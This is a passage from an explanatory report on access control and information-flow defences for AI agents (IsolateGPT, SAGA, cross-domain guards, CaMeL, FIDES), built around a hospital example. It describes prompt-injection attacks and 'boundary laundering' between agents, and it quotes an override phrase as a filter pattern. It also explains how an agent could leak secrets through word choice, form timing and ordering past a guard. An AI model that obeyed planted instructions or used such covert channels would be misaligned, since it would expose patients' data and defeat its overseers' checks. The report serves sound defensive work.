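Narrowing each delegation also fails to enforce a limit on the whole task. If a clinician authorises one booking and the referral agent allows two helpers to make one booking each, both can obey their limits and still leave the patient with two appointments. To prevent this, helpers must reserve the single booking in a shared record before making it. Retries can also create duplicate bookings. The first booking may have gone through despite a timeout, and an agent that tries again with different wording may get past a check for duplicates. Cancelling a token blocks later requests, but it cannot recall data already sent or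 reliably stop a request that the other system is already processing.

### NIST's plan to reuse existing standards

In February 2026 NIST asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed building example systems from commercial products and publishing a practical guide. Besides the Model Context Protocol, they listed these standards:

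| Standard | What it does | Possible use at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Defines how to issue and use access tokens | Permit one payment request |
| OpenID Connect | Adds proof of identity to OAuth | Show which clinician is using the referral agent |
| SPIFFE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | Prove that the records agent is making a request |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Remove a retired agent everywhere |
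| Next Generation Access Control | Bases permissions on attributes of users and data, and can update them after an event | End access when a clinician leaves the case |

Reusing these standards would spare organisations from building a second identity system for agents, but the standards do not cover every case. According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, the usual OAuth method for acting on a user's behalf works for a single delegation but does not fully handle chains in which one agent delegates to a second, which then calls a third. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents require detailed control from identity systems that are still maturing.

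The concept paper also raises the question of how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Zhou and Zhang suggest starting with the choice of plan. If the referral agent could get a good enough summary either by working on the hospital's computers or by sending the evidence to an outside service, it should choose the plan its permissions already cover. When it is not yet clear what the task requires, the hospital could first authorise a limited search and require separate approval for anything more.

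The project's first phase covers agents inside organisations and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would help the hospital more with its own agents than with an unfamiliar booking agent on the web.

The comment period closed on 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a NIST talk in November. The project page of NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a hub for further material. The centre now accepts feedback continuously. It still lists the project as soliciting comments and has not yet published the practical guide.

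NIST staff have meanwhile published two posts on the subject: *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. Drawing on the public comments, NIST observed that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* lists shared credentials, tokens that never change, overly broad roles and excessive approval prompts. The hospital could fix all of these before any standard for agents exists.

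In September NIST (2026) finalised one of the supporting documents, a set of guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026) reported that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and cancelling tokens. However, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quoted the official Doug Cossa as saying that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents.

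### What the two main protocols enforce

The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, cover only part of this process. Zhou and Zhang found in November 2026 that both standardise how the two ends of a connection authenticate and express broad permissions. Neither ties authority to a particular operation, such as sending one document to one recipient.

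The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for authorisation. Authorisation was optional in the November 2025 version, but servers that used it had to reject tokens issued for other services and could not pass a client's token on. These rules stop a tool from reusing the hospital's token elsewhere, but the hospital still has to decide what each token permits. The protocol also lets a server request information from the user. Captain Compliance notes a warning in the specification against requesting secrets this way, so a careful deployer would block requests for secrets at the gateway.

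In the Agent2Agent protocol, a signed card can show a hospital which clinic a booking agent belongs to, but the hospital must decide for itself whether that agent may learn a patient's name. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) found that the protocol's first version had no central register and no way to specify or enforce which agents could contact one another. Signed cards were added later, but they do not limit which agents an agent may contact.

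With either protocol, the organisations that deploy the agents must therefore add contact lists, limits on content, human approvals and checks on chains of delegation.

### A trusted hub inside one organisation

One way to add these controls is to route every exchange through a trusted program. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, built such a system for AI assistants that use apps from outside developers. These assistants often load every app's instructions into the same model's context, where a malicious app can influence the others. IsolateGPT gives each app its own compartment, with a separate instance of the model and a separate memory. Suppose an email app needs a file from a cloud storage app:

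1. The email app's compartment asks the hub for help with finding a file. It does not know which other apps the user has installed.
2. The hub chooses a suitable app and returns the required format for the request and the reply, with a temporary identifier in place of the app's name.
3. The email app's model fills in the request. Ordinary software checks the format and discards the request if it is malformed.
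4. The hub compares the request with its own plan for the user's task. It asks the user for permission and adds a warning if the request is unexpected.
5. If the user agrees, the hub forwards the request. The reply returns through the same kinds of checks.

Users can grant permission once, for a session or permanently, but they cannot give permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

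Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4. The attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time without isolation, while on IsolateGPT 7.6% got as far as a request for the user's permission, always with a warning. Wu and colleagues assumed that users would refuse, which may be optimistic because users of Claude Code often approved its prompts, although most of those were presumably for harmless steps. Even if users had approved every request, at most 7.6% of the attacks could have succeeded.

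In another test, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight through a travel app that asked for personal information. The system without isolation gave the travel app the medical history. IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing any stored details. When the user refused, the travel app received none of them, so the user had to enter the ones it needed by hand.

Isolation did not reduce the accuracy of the final answers in the tests that used apps, but it slowed the system down. The table shows the average time per request.

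| Kind of request | Requests | Without isolation | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
| Several apps that work together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT adds an overhead of under 30% for about three-quarters of the test requests. That figure is a poor guide for connected agents, because 62 of the 103 requests used one app or none. When apps had to work together, the average time doubled. The measurements also leave out the time people take to decide on permissions, because the test granted them all automatically. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Current models are faster and cheaper, but the design still needs extra model calls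 to plan and to retrieve memories.

The hospital could put its records and referral agents in separate compartments and check their exchanges at a hub. But IsolateGPT's hub keeps a history of the user's interactions with every app. A hospital hub that did the same would hold data from every agent in one place, so the hospital would have to limit what the hub stores. The design also assumes that everyone trusts the hub, and an insurer is unlikely to let the hospital's hub control its agents.

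### Control between organisations

SAGA is a design for agents with different owners. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of owners and agents and enforces each owner's contact policy, but the agents' messages do not pass through it. The hospital's policy could let the insurer's claims agent contact the referral agent and exclude the insurer's marketing agent. Contact would then work as follows:

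1. Someone at each organisation, whose identity the Provider has verified, registers its agents. The hospital also uploads a supply of one-time keys for the referral agent.
2. The claims agent asks the Provider for access to the referral agent. The Provider checks the hospital's policy and hands over one key.
3. The two agents use this key and the claims agent's own long-term key to calculate a shared secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out.
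4. The referral agent issues a token encrypted with that secret. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The agents communicate directly until the token runs out. The claims agent must then return to the Provider for another key.

If the hospital allows the claims agent 15 keys and each token covers ten requests, the agent can make at most 150 requests before the hospital has to renew its access. A smaller allowance would also limit an agent that keeps repeating a request for private data until it gets an answer.

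Checking more often takes more time. For m requests, with Q requests allowed per token, the total delay is

(R + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉

Here R is the time for a round trip to the Provider, t is the time for the cryptography, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Syros and colleagues measured t at 7 milliseconds. If a round trip takes 150 milliseconds and each token covers ten requests, the delay for 100 requests is 1.57 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds per request. With one request per token, it would be 157 milliseconds per request. In trials in which agents scheduled meetings, filed expenses and wrote a blog post, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

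Syros and colleagues also tried eight kinds of attack. The system blocked seven, including attempts to use another agent's token and to contact an agent without permission. In the eighth, the attacker's agent had a valid token, so it could keep sending requests until the token expired or reached its limit. An attacker who takes over a legitimate agent can also use its existing tokens and contact other agents whose policies allow it. The hospital can block the agent from getting new keys only after it notices the problem.

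The hospital and insurer would also have to agree on who runs the Provider. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the rules and that nobody can tamper with its registers. Even an honest Provider can see which agents contact one another, and frequent contact with a psychiatric clinic's agent could itself be sensitive. A follow-up, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), examines attacks by participants that break the protocol's rules.

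### Can an authorised agent still be misled?

An agent with a valid identity and a valid token can still act on a planted instruction or a forged document.

Narrow permissions limit the harm a misled agent can do. If the referral agent's token covers one patient and one insurer, the agent cannot use it to collect other patients' files or send them to a stranger. It could still mark a routine operation as urgent, because setting the urgency is part of its job.

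The hospital can also check each action against the agent's normal behaviour. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records an agent doing legitimate work and learns which inputs each tool normally receives and which tool calls follow one another. It then raises an alarm or stops the agent when a call does not fit. For instance, an agent may be allowed both to export a file and to send an email, but the system can block an email that follows an export if that sequence never occurred in the recordings. The method assumes that nobody misled the agent while it was being recorded, and it may block legitimate tasks that are new. It would probably miss the false "urgent" too, because that value is normal where it appears.

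Another defence is to limit which decisions each source of information can influence. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent choose among actions it is already permitted to take and information that would give it new permissions. The referral agent may look up the insurer's address in the hospital's directory, but a clinic's letter should not be able to add a second recipient. Restricting a source to "yes" or "no" is not enough, because a single "yes" from a source with no authority could still release a patient's record. Labels that follow data through a system can help enforce these distinctions.

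For the riskiest actions, the hospital can require a person to approve the exact operation. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a trusted program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved. This would prevent a misled agent from using approval for a scan to book surgery, but the person may still approve a mistaken request.

A valid identity shows that a message came from software that holds a particular key, and that a trusted authority linked the key to a particular owner. It does not show that the owner still controls the agent, that the agent understood its task or that the message is true. The request to operate on the wrong knee could pass every such check if an authorised agent sent it on behalf of a real clinician.

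## What may safely pass between networks of different secrecy?

Identity checks control who may send a message, but the hospital must also control what the message contains, especially if it keeps its most sensitive data on a separate network. Suppose it puts the patient files and the records agent on a closed network, and runs the referral agent on an ordinary one that can reach the insurer. Referrals still have to cross from the first to the second. Military and intelligence organisations have long had this problem, and operators of power stations and factories have it too. They use one-way links, filters that inspect each message, and people who approve what leaves.

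The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) points out that a USB stick used to carry files between networks is itself a temporary connection, often without the filtering and record-keeping of a permanent one. Attackers have used such media to get into closed networks.

### One-way links

A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. In a typical design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a sensor, so a mistake in the software settings cannot open a route back.

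*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in six other countries, applies the idea to industrial plants. It recommends sending the plant's database of sensor readings over a one-way link to a copy in a buffer zone, where office systems can query it. The pump-failure predictor described earlier could work from this copy. If attackers got into the office network, the plant could cut its other connections and leave this one open, so engineers elsewhere could still see the readings.

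A diode controls the direction of data but not its content.

| Direction | What the diode prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the closed network | Commands or malicious code coming back over the link | Secret data leaves |
| Into the closed network | Data leaving over the link | Malicious code or a planted instruction arrives |

The sender also gets no reply. Most network software relies on confirmation that data has arrived, so programs at each end of a diode have to convert the traffic into a form that needs none. The hospital could number its referrals so that staff on the ordinary network would notice a missing one, but they would have to telephone to ask for it again. Similarly, an AI system behind an inward diode can read a daily delivery of medical guidelines but cannot search the web, so it is more restricted than ISOO's asymmetric systems.

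Many tasks need traffic in both directions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a common design with a separate diode for each direction and filters suited to each flow. NCSC and its partners warn against a version in which software on the more trusted side both processes the untrusted content and manages the traffic. A malicious message could exploit a flaw in that software, and the outward diode would then carry stolen data out. NCSC and its partners expect hardware to check the structure of untrusted content before that software reads it.

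### Guards and human release

A cross-domain guard is a device or program that inspects and filters what passes between networks of different secrecy. Following the Australian Signals Directorate's principles, a guard could handle a message in these steps:

1. It blocks everything by default and accepts messages only from authorised senders.
2. It ends the sender's network connection, extracts the content and opens a new connection on the other side, which keeps out malicious network traffic.
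3. It converts files to a standard format, or takes them apart and rebuilds them without anything the format does not allow. This can remove hidden code.
4. It compares the content with a schema, a fixed description of what a valid message looks like. In a fixed-format message, one field gives the classification, and the guard checks that the destination may hold material at that level.
5. It blocks the traffic or raises an alarm if messages are unusually large, frequent or oddly timed.
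6. It records its decision. If part of the guard fails, it normally blocks everything until staff have repaired it.

These steps may run on several machines. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that one appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that NCSC now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and is retiring its older designs for importing and exporting data.

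Guards are expensive to run, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that confidence in their checks falls as the data becomes more complex. A program can check a temperature reading almost completely, but not a forty-page report with embedded images.

For complex documents, organisations often add human release, in which a person who knows the subject approves each item before it leaves. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, people are bad at spotting hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as documents become longer or more frequent. The reviewer therefore needs software that reveals what an ordinary screen does not show, such as deleted text still in the file. Agents make the job harder because they can write far more than anyone can read carefully. Anthropic saw attention decline in the same way with Claude Code's approval prompts.

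### Why free text gets past a filter

Suppose the hospital's guard blocks any outgoing message that contains "psychiatric", "depression" or the name of a psychiatric drug. The records agent could still write that a patient "has seen Dr Lee on the fourth floor every Tuesday since March". Anyone who knows that psychiatry is on the fourth floor can infer that the patient is receiving psychiatric care. The agent could do this without malice, because a model that has learned to avoid certain words may describe the same fact in others. The filter would also block harmless messages, such as a knee scan report that mentions a "depression" in the surface of the shinbone. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that word filters alone will not stop deliberate leaks.

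Free text entering the closed network can carry an instruction that a language model may follow. Converting the file does little to prevent this, because conversion is meant to remove hidden code while preserving the meaning of the text, including any instructions. A command planted in a clinic's letter, for example, remains in the converted file.

The guard could search for obvious phrases such as "ignore your instructions". It would have more trouble catching "patients from this clinic are normally treated as urgent", which reads like background information but could change what an agent does.

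The hospital could use another language model as the filter. It would recognise many paraphrases that a word list misses, but it may have no information about what is on the fourth floor, and the text it inspects can mislead it. It is useful as an additional check on messages that a simpler guard or a person also examines. Even a careful reader may miss a message hidden in a model's choice of ordinary words.

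### Replacing text with forms

The main remedy is to replace free text with structured handoffs, such as the insurance claims form described earlier. Reid and colleagues rank these handoffs among the most valuable technical controls for agents within one organisation.

A form reduces ambiguity because missing information shows up as an empty field. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the agent stops and asks. This works only if the form allows an empty field or "unknown", because a model that has to choose a value may invent one.

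A form can also keep out smuggled instructions, since "orthopaedics, urgent, 14 March" has no room for a command. But a single field that leads to free text can undo this protection, as when the insurer's agent opens the letters listed under "documents" on the claims form. Text can also be hidden in a field that looks fixed. NCSC and its partners give the example of base64, which writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A check that only counts characters would accept an encoded sentence, so they advise decoding the field and checking its contents.

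A form can still contain false values, such as "left knee" when the injury is to the right knee, or "urgent" when the case is not urgent. Software can reject implausible values, such as an accident dated before the policy began, but most mistakes are plausible. If the scan report records the side of the body in its own field, a program on the closed network could compare it with the referral before releasing the form. The hospital would catch the error without showing the report to anyone new.

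Forms can keep some data away from agents. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which agents work with placeholders such as "patient 7". A trusted program outside the agents inserts the patient's name only after checking that the recipient may have it.

### How much can a form carry?

A field with n permitted values can carry at most log₂ n bits of information, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose the hospital's referral form offers 8 departments, 4 levels of urgency and 30 dates, and a trusted program adds the patient's identity. The most that the records agent can send in one form is

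log₂ 8 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 30 ≈ 3 + 2 + 4.9 = 9.9 bits

One hundred forms a day can carry about 990 bits, or 124 characters of plain text. A 3,000-character page is 24,000 bits and would take about 24 days to send at that rate. Adding a 200-character comment box would let each form carry another 1,600 bits, about 160 times as much as the rest of the form.

The agent could reach the limit of 9.9 bits only by choosing every value freely, and staff would soon notice if it sent knee patients to cardiology. The hospital can lower the limit to 6.9 bits by having ordinary software copy the department from the clinician's order. This follows Lampson's purchase order example, with the owner of the data filling in the fields. Rounding numbers also lowers the limit. A claim for any amount up to $100,000, given to the cent, has ten million possible values and can carry 23 bits. Rounded to the nearest hundred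 dollars, it can carry about 10.

The limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. Whether a patient has a psychiatric history is a single bit, which a compromised agent could reveal by choosing between two dates if the recipient knew the code. A nine-digit identity number would fit in four forms, and a 128-bit encryption key in 13. But copying out whole patient files would take years.

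An agent can also pass hidden information through the timing and order of its forms. If it can choose the second within a minute when it sends each form, it gains another log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits per form. Even if other software filled in every field, an agent that could arrange 100 different forms in any order could convey about 525 bits through their order alone. A guard can remove most of this capacity by holding the forms and releasing them at fixed times in a fixed order, but urgent referrals would then have to wait for the next batch. The Australian Signals Directorate considers it unlikely that any guard can eliminate hidden channels when the data is complex, so the realistic aim is to slow them down.

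### When permitted facts add up

Messages that are harmless separately can reveal a restricted fact together. Suppose the hospital has 200,000 patients and sends a research partner three tables about the same numbered referrals. One gives the department, another the patient's postal district and another the year of birth. With 8 departments, 50 districts and 80 birth years, there are 32,000 combinations. If patients were spread evenly, each combination would fit only about six of them. Someone who knew a neighbour's age could make a good guess at whether the neighbour was seeing a psychiatrist. On a military network, a fuel order, a list of cancelled leave and a request for a weather forecast might together reveal a planned operation.

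To catch this, a guard would need a record of what each recipient has already received and a list of restricted combinations. Nobody can list every such combination in advance, and the recipient may have other information the hospital doesn't know about. The record itself would also become a sensitive collection.

Reid and colleagues warn that a population of agents may recombine leaked data in ways that no single assessment would anticipate. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to check what else the receiving network is connected to, since data released to one network may spill into another with weaker protection. For the hospital, this means asking where the insurer's agent sends the forms it receives.

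Releasing less precise values reduces the risk. If the hospital gave the research partner ten-year age bands instead of birth years, each combination would fit about 60 patients. This works for research but not for a payment request, because the insurer has to know whose operation it is paying for.

### What a narrow channel costs

If a referral form records only one of eight departments and one of four levels of urgency, the surgeon cannot learn from it that a patient takes blood thinners. The hospital could add a yes-or-no field for this, which would add one bit to each referral, but it cannot foresee everything a surgeon may need to know. For unusual cases, it could allow a written note that a person must approve. At ten minutes per review, notes on five of the day's 100 referrals would take 50 minutes to review, and notes on all 100 would take almost 17 hours.

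The hospital would therefore have to avoid adding a comment box for convenience. It should also review the form regularly, because staff who cannot say what they need to on it will probably use another channel, such as email.

Sometimes it is better to move the work than the data. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking, before building a new link, whether people could do the task within an existing network. If the records agent needs ten pages of notes to judge how urgent a referral is, it can read them inside the closed network and send out only the urgency level. The referral agent cannot check that judgement without the notes, so a clinician with access to them should check it.

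### AI on networks with several levels of secrecy

The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies put commercial models on classified networks, but a model can work on such a network without passing anything to another network. The US Air Force's plans go further. Its architecture for AI includes cross-domain solutions, according to a spokesperson quoted in GovCIO's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*, but this does not establish that agents at different levels of secrecy already exchange messages through them.

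*How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force also wants to automate multi-level security. A multi-level system holds information of different classifications together and shows each user only what they may see. However, an AI system searching for relevant documents may retrieve one that the analyst is not cleared to read. Ron Wilcom, an executive at a contractor, recommends filtering the search by each document's attributes and keeping the model and its prompts inside the secure network. Separate collections for each level would be simpler to protect, but Wilcom argues that they can lose context. The Australian Signals Directorate was more cautious about multi-level systems in general. In guidance last updated in 2021, it judged them very difficult to assure and noted that none were authorised in Australia.

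The clearest documented case concerns AI that helps classify information by secrecy. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an October memo ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have traditionally made. According to the memo, existing procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap useful data where other parts of the department cannot reach it.

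Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human labelling errors, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify information faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified items. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If AI reviewed them all and wrongly cleared one page in a thousand, 140,000 pages would carry too low a classification, and a guard that relied on the classification field would let them all through.

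## Can labels on data guarantee that secrets stay in and hostile instructions stay out?

A cross-domain guard checks a message's classification once, at the border between two networks. Information-flow control also uses labels inside the system. Ordinary software labels each piece of data, copies those labels to whatever an agent derives from the data, and blocks any flow the labels forbid. Because this software runs outside the model, text that misleads the model cannot change the labels. The method can provide guarantees if the labels are correct, but agents working under it usually finish fewer tasks.

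### Secrecy, trust and the lattice

The rules for secrecy come from military computing. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) modeled a computer system mathematically and precisely defined security and compromise. The model that grew out of this report has two main rules. A program may not read data above its own secrecy level, and a program that is reading secret data may not write to anywhere less secret. Clerks with paper files already followed the first rule. The second matters more for software, because a program with legitimate access could otherwise copy a secret file into a public one.

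In a 1977 report, Biba applied similar reasoning to trustworthiness, which security researchers call integrity. Under Biba's rule, as Girrens and Wang (2026) summarise it in *SPA*, data of low integrity should not influence an action that requires higher integrity. Secrecy and integrity are independent, so each piece of data needs separate labels for the two. A public web page contains no secrets but deserves little trust, so an agent may repeat it to anyone but should not follow instructions in it. A patient's psychiatric notes are both reliable and secret.

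Agents usually combine several sources, so the software has to decide how to label the result. Denning (1976) proposed arranging the labels in a *lattice*, where any two labels have a single least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Suppose a hospital uses the labels "orthopaedic" and "psychiatric", neither of which is stricter than the other. A summary of one file of each kind gets the label "orthopaedic and psychiatric", and only people cleared for both may read it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) treats Denning's axioms as a theoretical foundation for models such as Bell and LaPadula's.

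The secrecy label can also be a list of the people who may read the data. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text drawn from both.

### The rule for an agent

It is hard to tell which of a language model's inputs influenced its output. The basic rule therefore assumes that everything in an agent's context, meaning all the text the model can currently see, may have influenced what it writes next. The context takes the most restrictive secrecy label and the least trusted integrity label of everything the agent has read. For items x₁ to xₙ:

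R(context) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

I(context) = min{I(x₁), I(x₂), …, I(xₙ)}

Here R(x) is the set of people and organisations that may learn x, and I(x) is 1 if x comes from a trusted source and 0 otherwise. The software checks both labels before each action. The agent may send data to a set of recipients D only if D ⊆ R(context), and may take a consequential action, such as booking an operating theatre or requesting payment, only if I(context) = 1.

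The hospital might label the data for a knee referral as follows:

| Data | Who may learn it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's request | Clinician, surgeon, insurer | Yes |
| Scan report | Clinician, surgeon, insurer | Yes |
| Psychiatric history | Clinician | Yes |
| Letter from an outside clinic | Clinician, surgeon, insurer | No |

If the referral agent reads the clinician's request and the scan report, its context is trusted and the insurer is a permitted reader, so the software allows the payment request.

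If the agent also reads the psychiatric history, the clinician becomes the only permitted reader, and the software blocks the payment request, even if it mentions only the knee, because the software doesn't examine the message's content. The agent can't send anything to the surgeon or the insurer until it starts again with a clean context. The spread of restrictive labels through a system until they block useful work is called label creep.

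The clinic's letter causes a different problem. It contains nothing that must be kept from the insurer, but once the agent has read it, the context is untrusted and the agent cannot book or request anything. This blocks any instruction planted in the letter, but it also blocks ordinary referrals, most of which begin with a letter. The designs below are meant to let an agent use such a letter without trusting it.

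None of these labeling systems checks whether data is true. If all of a summary's sources were trusted, the summary is still labeled trusted even when it names the wrong knee.

### Planning before reading

One approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and others that builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison. Suppose a clinician asks an agent to read a clinic's letter and book the appointment it calls for. CaMeL would work like this:

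1. A planning model reads the clinician's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the department and urgency, and books an appointment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the letter as a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. The program passes the letter to a second model, the quarantined model, which extracts the department and urgency. This model has no tools.
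4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks this information against the hospital's policies.

If the letter contains a command to email the patient's file to a stranger, the command may fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot send email and the program has no step for doing so. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that untrusted data cannot add a step to the plan.

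Untrusted data can still affect the values the plan uses. The letter could make the quarantined model report "urgent" for a routine case. If the program has a separate branch for urgent cases, the letter can also determine which branch runs. The policies in step 4 can stop the program from sending private data to an unauthorised recipient, but they cannot verify that a permitted value is correct.

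The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter works properly. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. For example, a program might set a flag to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the letter says the case is urgent. If the flag stays "no", the letter did not say the case is urgent, but the interpreter may not record that the flag depends on the letter.

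### Hiding values from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. It tracks the labels of the model's context and hides any data that would make them more restrictive:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each part. The sender's address in an email might be trusted and the body untrusted.
2. If a part would make the context's label stricter, the software stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
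3. The model can use that name in a later tool call. For example, it can send the contents of variable 1 to the clinician without reading them.
4. If the model needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model and limit the form of the answer, for example to "yes" or "no". It can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the stricter label.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels of the context and of the data in the call.

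FIDES can also record how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted letter stays untrusted, but a policy may let it influence an action because one bit is too small to contain a planted command. Whoever writes the policy must still consider what the answer controls.

For secrecy, FIDES guarantees that forbidden data does not pass directly into a message or file. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent books a longer appointment whenever a patient has a psychiatric history, an insurer may notice the pattern. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because blocking such inferences would essentially bar an agent from every publicly visible action after it had read anything secret. The guarantee also excludes timing and other side channels.

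The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times when FIDES hid data but did not enforce its policies, and never when it enforced them. The last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a hospital will not know in advance which fields an attacker will choose.

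Microsoft has begun to build the method into its products. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that carry labels in the Model Context Protocol's existing metadata fields, so that programs that don't support the labels can ignore them. An experimental option in GitHub's server for agents labels content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds isn't allowed to post publicly. This would stop an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants, in which a request planted in a public repository made an agent publish private code.

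Such labels are easy to apply but can be wrong. If the hospital treated everything in its own files as trusted, a clinic's letter would become trusted as soon as staff filed it.

### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three GPT-5.2 agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator handled the data as CaMeL requires, and neither changed its plan. But the orchestrator then put the summary into the text of its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an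 outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also proved that in any system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, where the agents can pass tool results to one another in their requests, some user request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, divides every request into two parts. The first contains instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The interpreter rejects the request if this part depends on the output of any tool. The second contains data in variables, which keep their labels and are hidden from the planning model. For example, a hospital's orchestrator could tell the referral agent to "book an appointment using the attached values" and put the department and urgency in the second part.

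The researchers adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each combination of model and defence. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

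Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. However, most of the improvement came from protecting the agents individually, and GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without added protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such a model needs no protection, since participants in a large public competition broke every frontier model tested. The protection from a structural defence such as CaMeL does not depend on how persuasive an attack is.

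Multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. It does not yet cover shared memory or agents that interact as equals. Its tests included no secrecy policies, so the results concern hostile instructions and not leaks. The hospital could use it for its own agents, but the insurer's agent is harder to include because it does not take orders from the hospital. The hospital would also have to trust the insurer's software to preserve the labels.

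### Memory across requests

Planted instructions can also persist in an agent's memory. Girrens and Wang designed SPA, published in August 2026, to keep saved text from misleading the planning model later, for example when a clinic's letter is saved on Monday and used on Tuesday.

SPA's planning model runs once per request, before any tool runs, and writes a complete plan in a restricted language with six kinds of step. A checker follows the labels through the whole plan. A step that depends on a condition also takes on the condition's label, which addresses the kind of gap Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. If any tool call would break a rule, SPA rejects the plan before the first action. The planning model gets no second attempt, so it cannot revise an unsafe plan until it passes.

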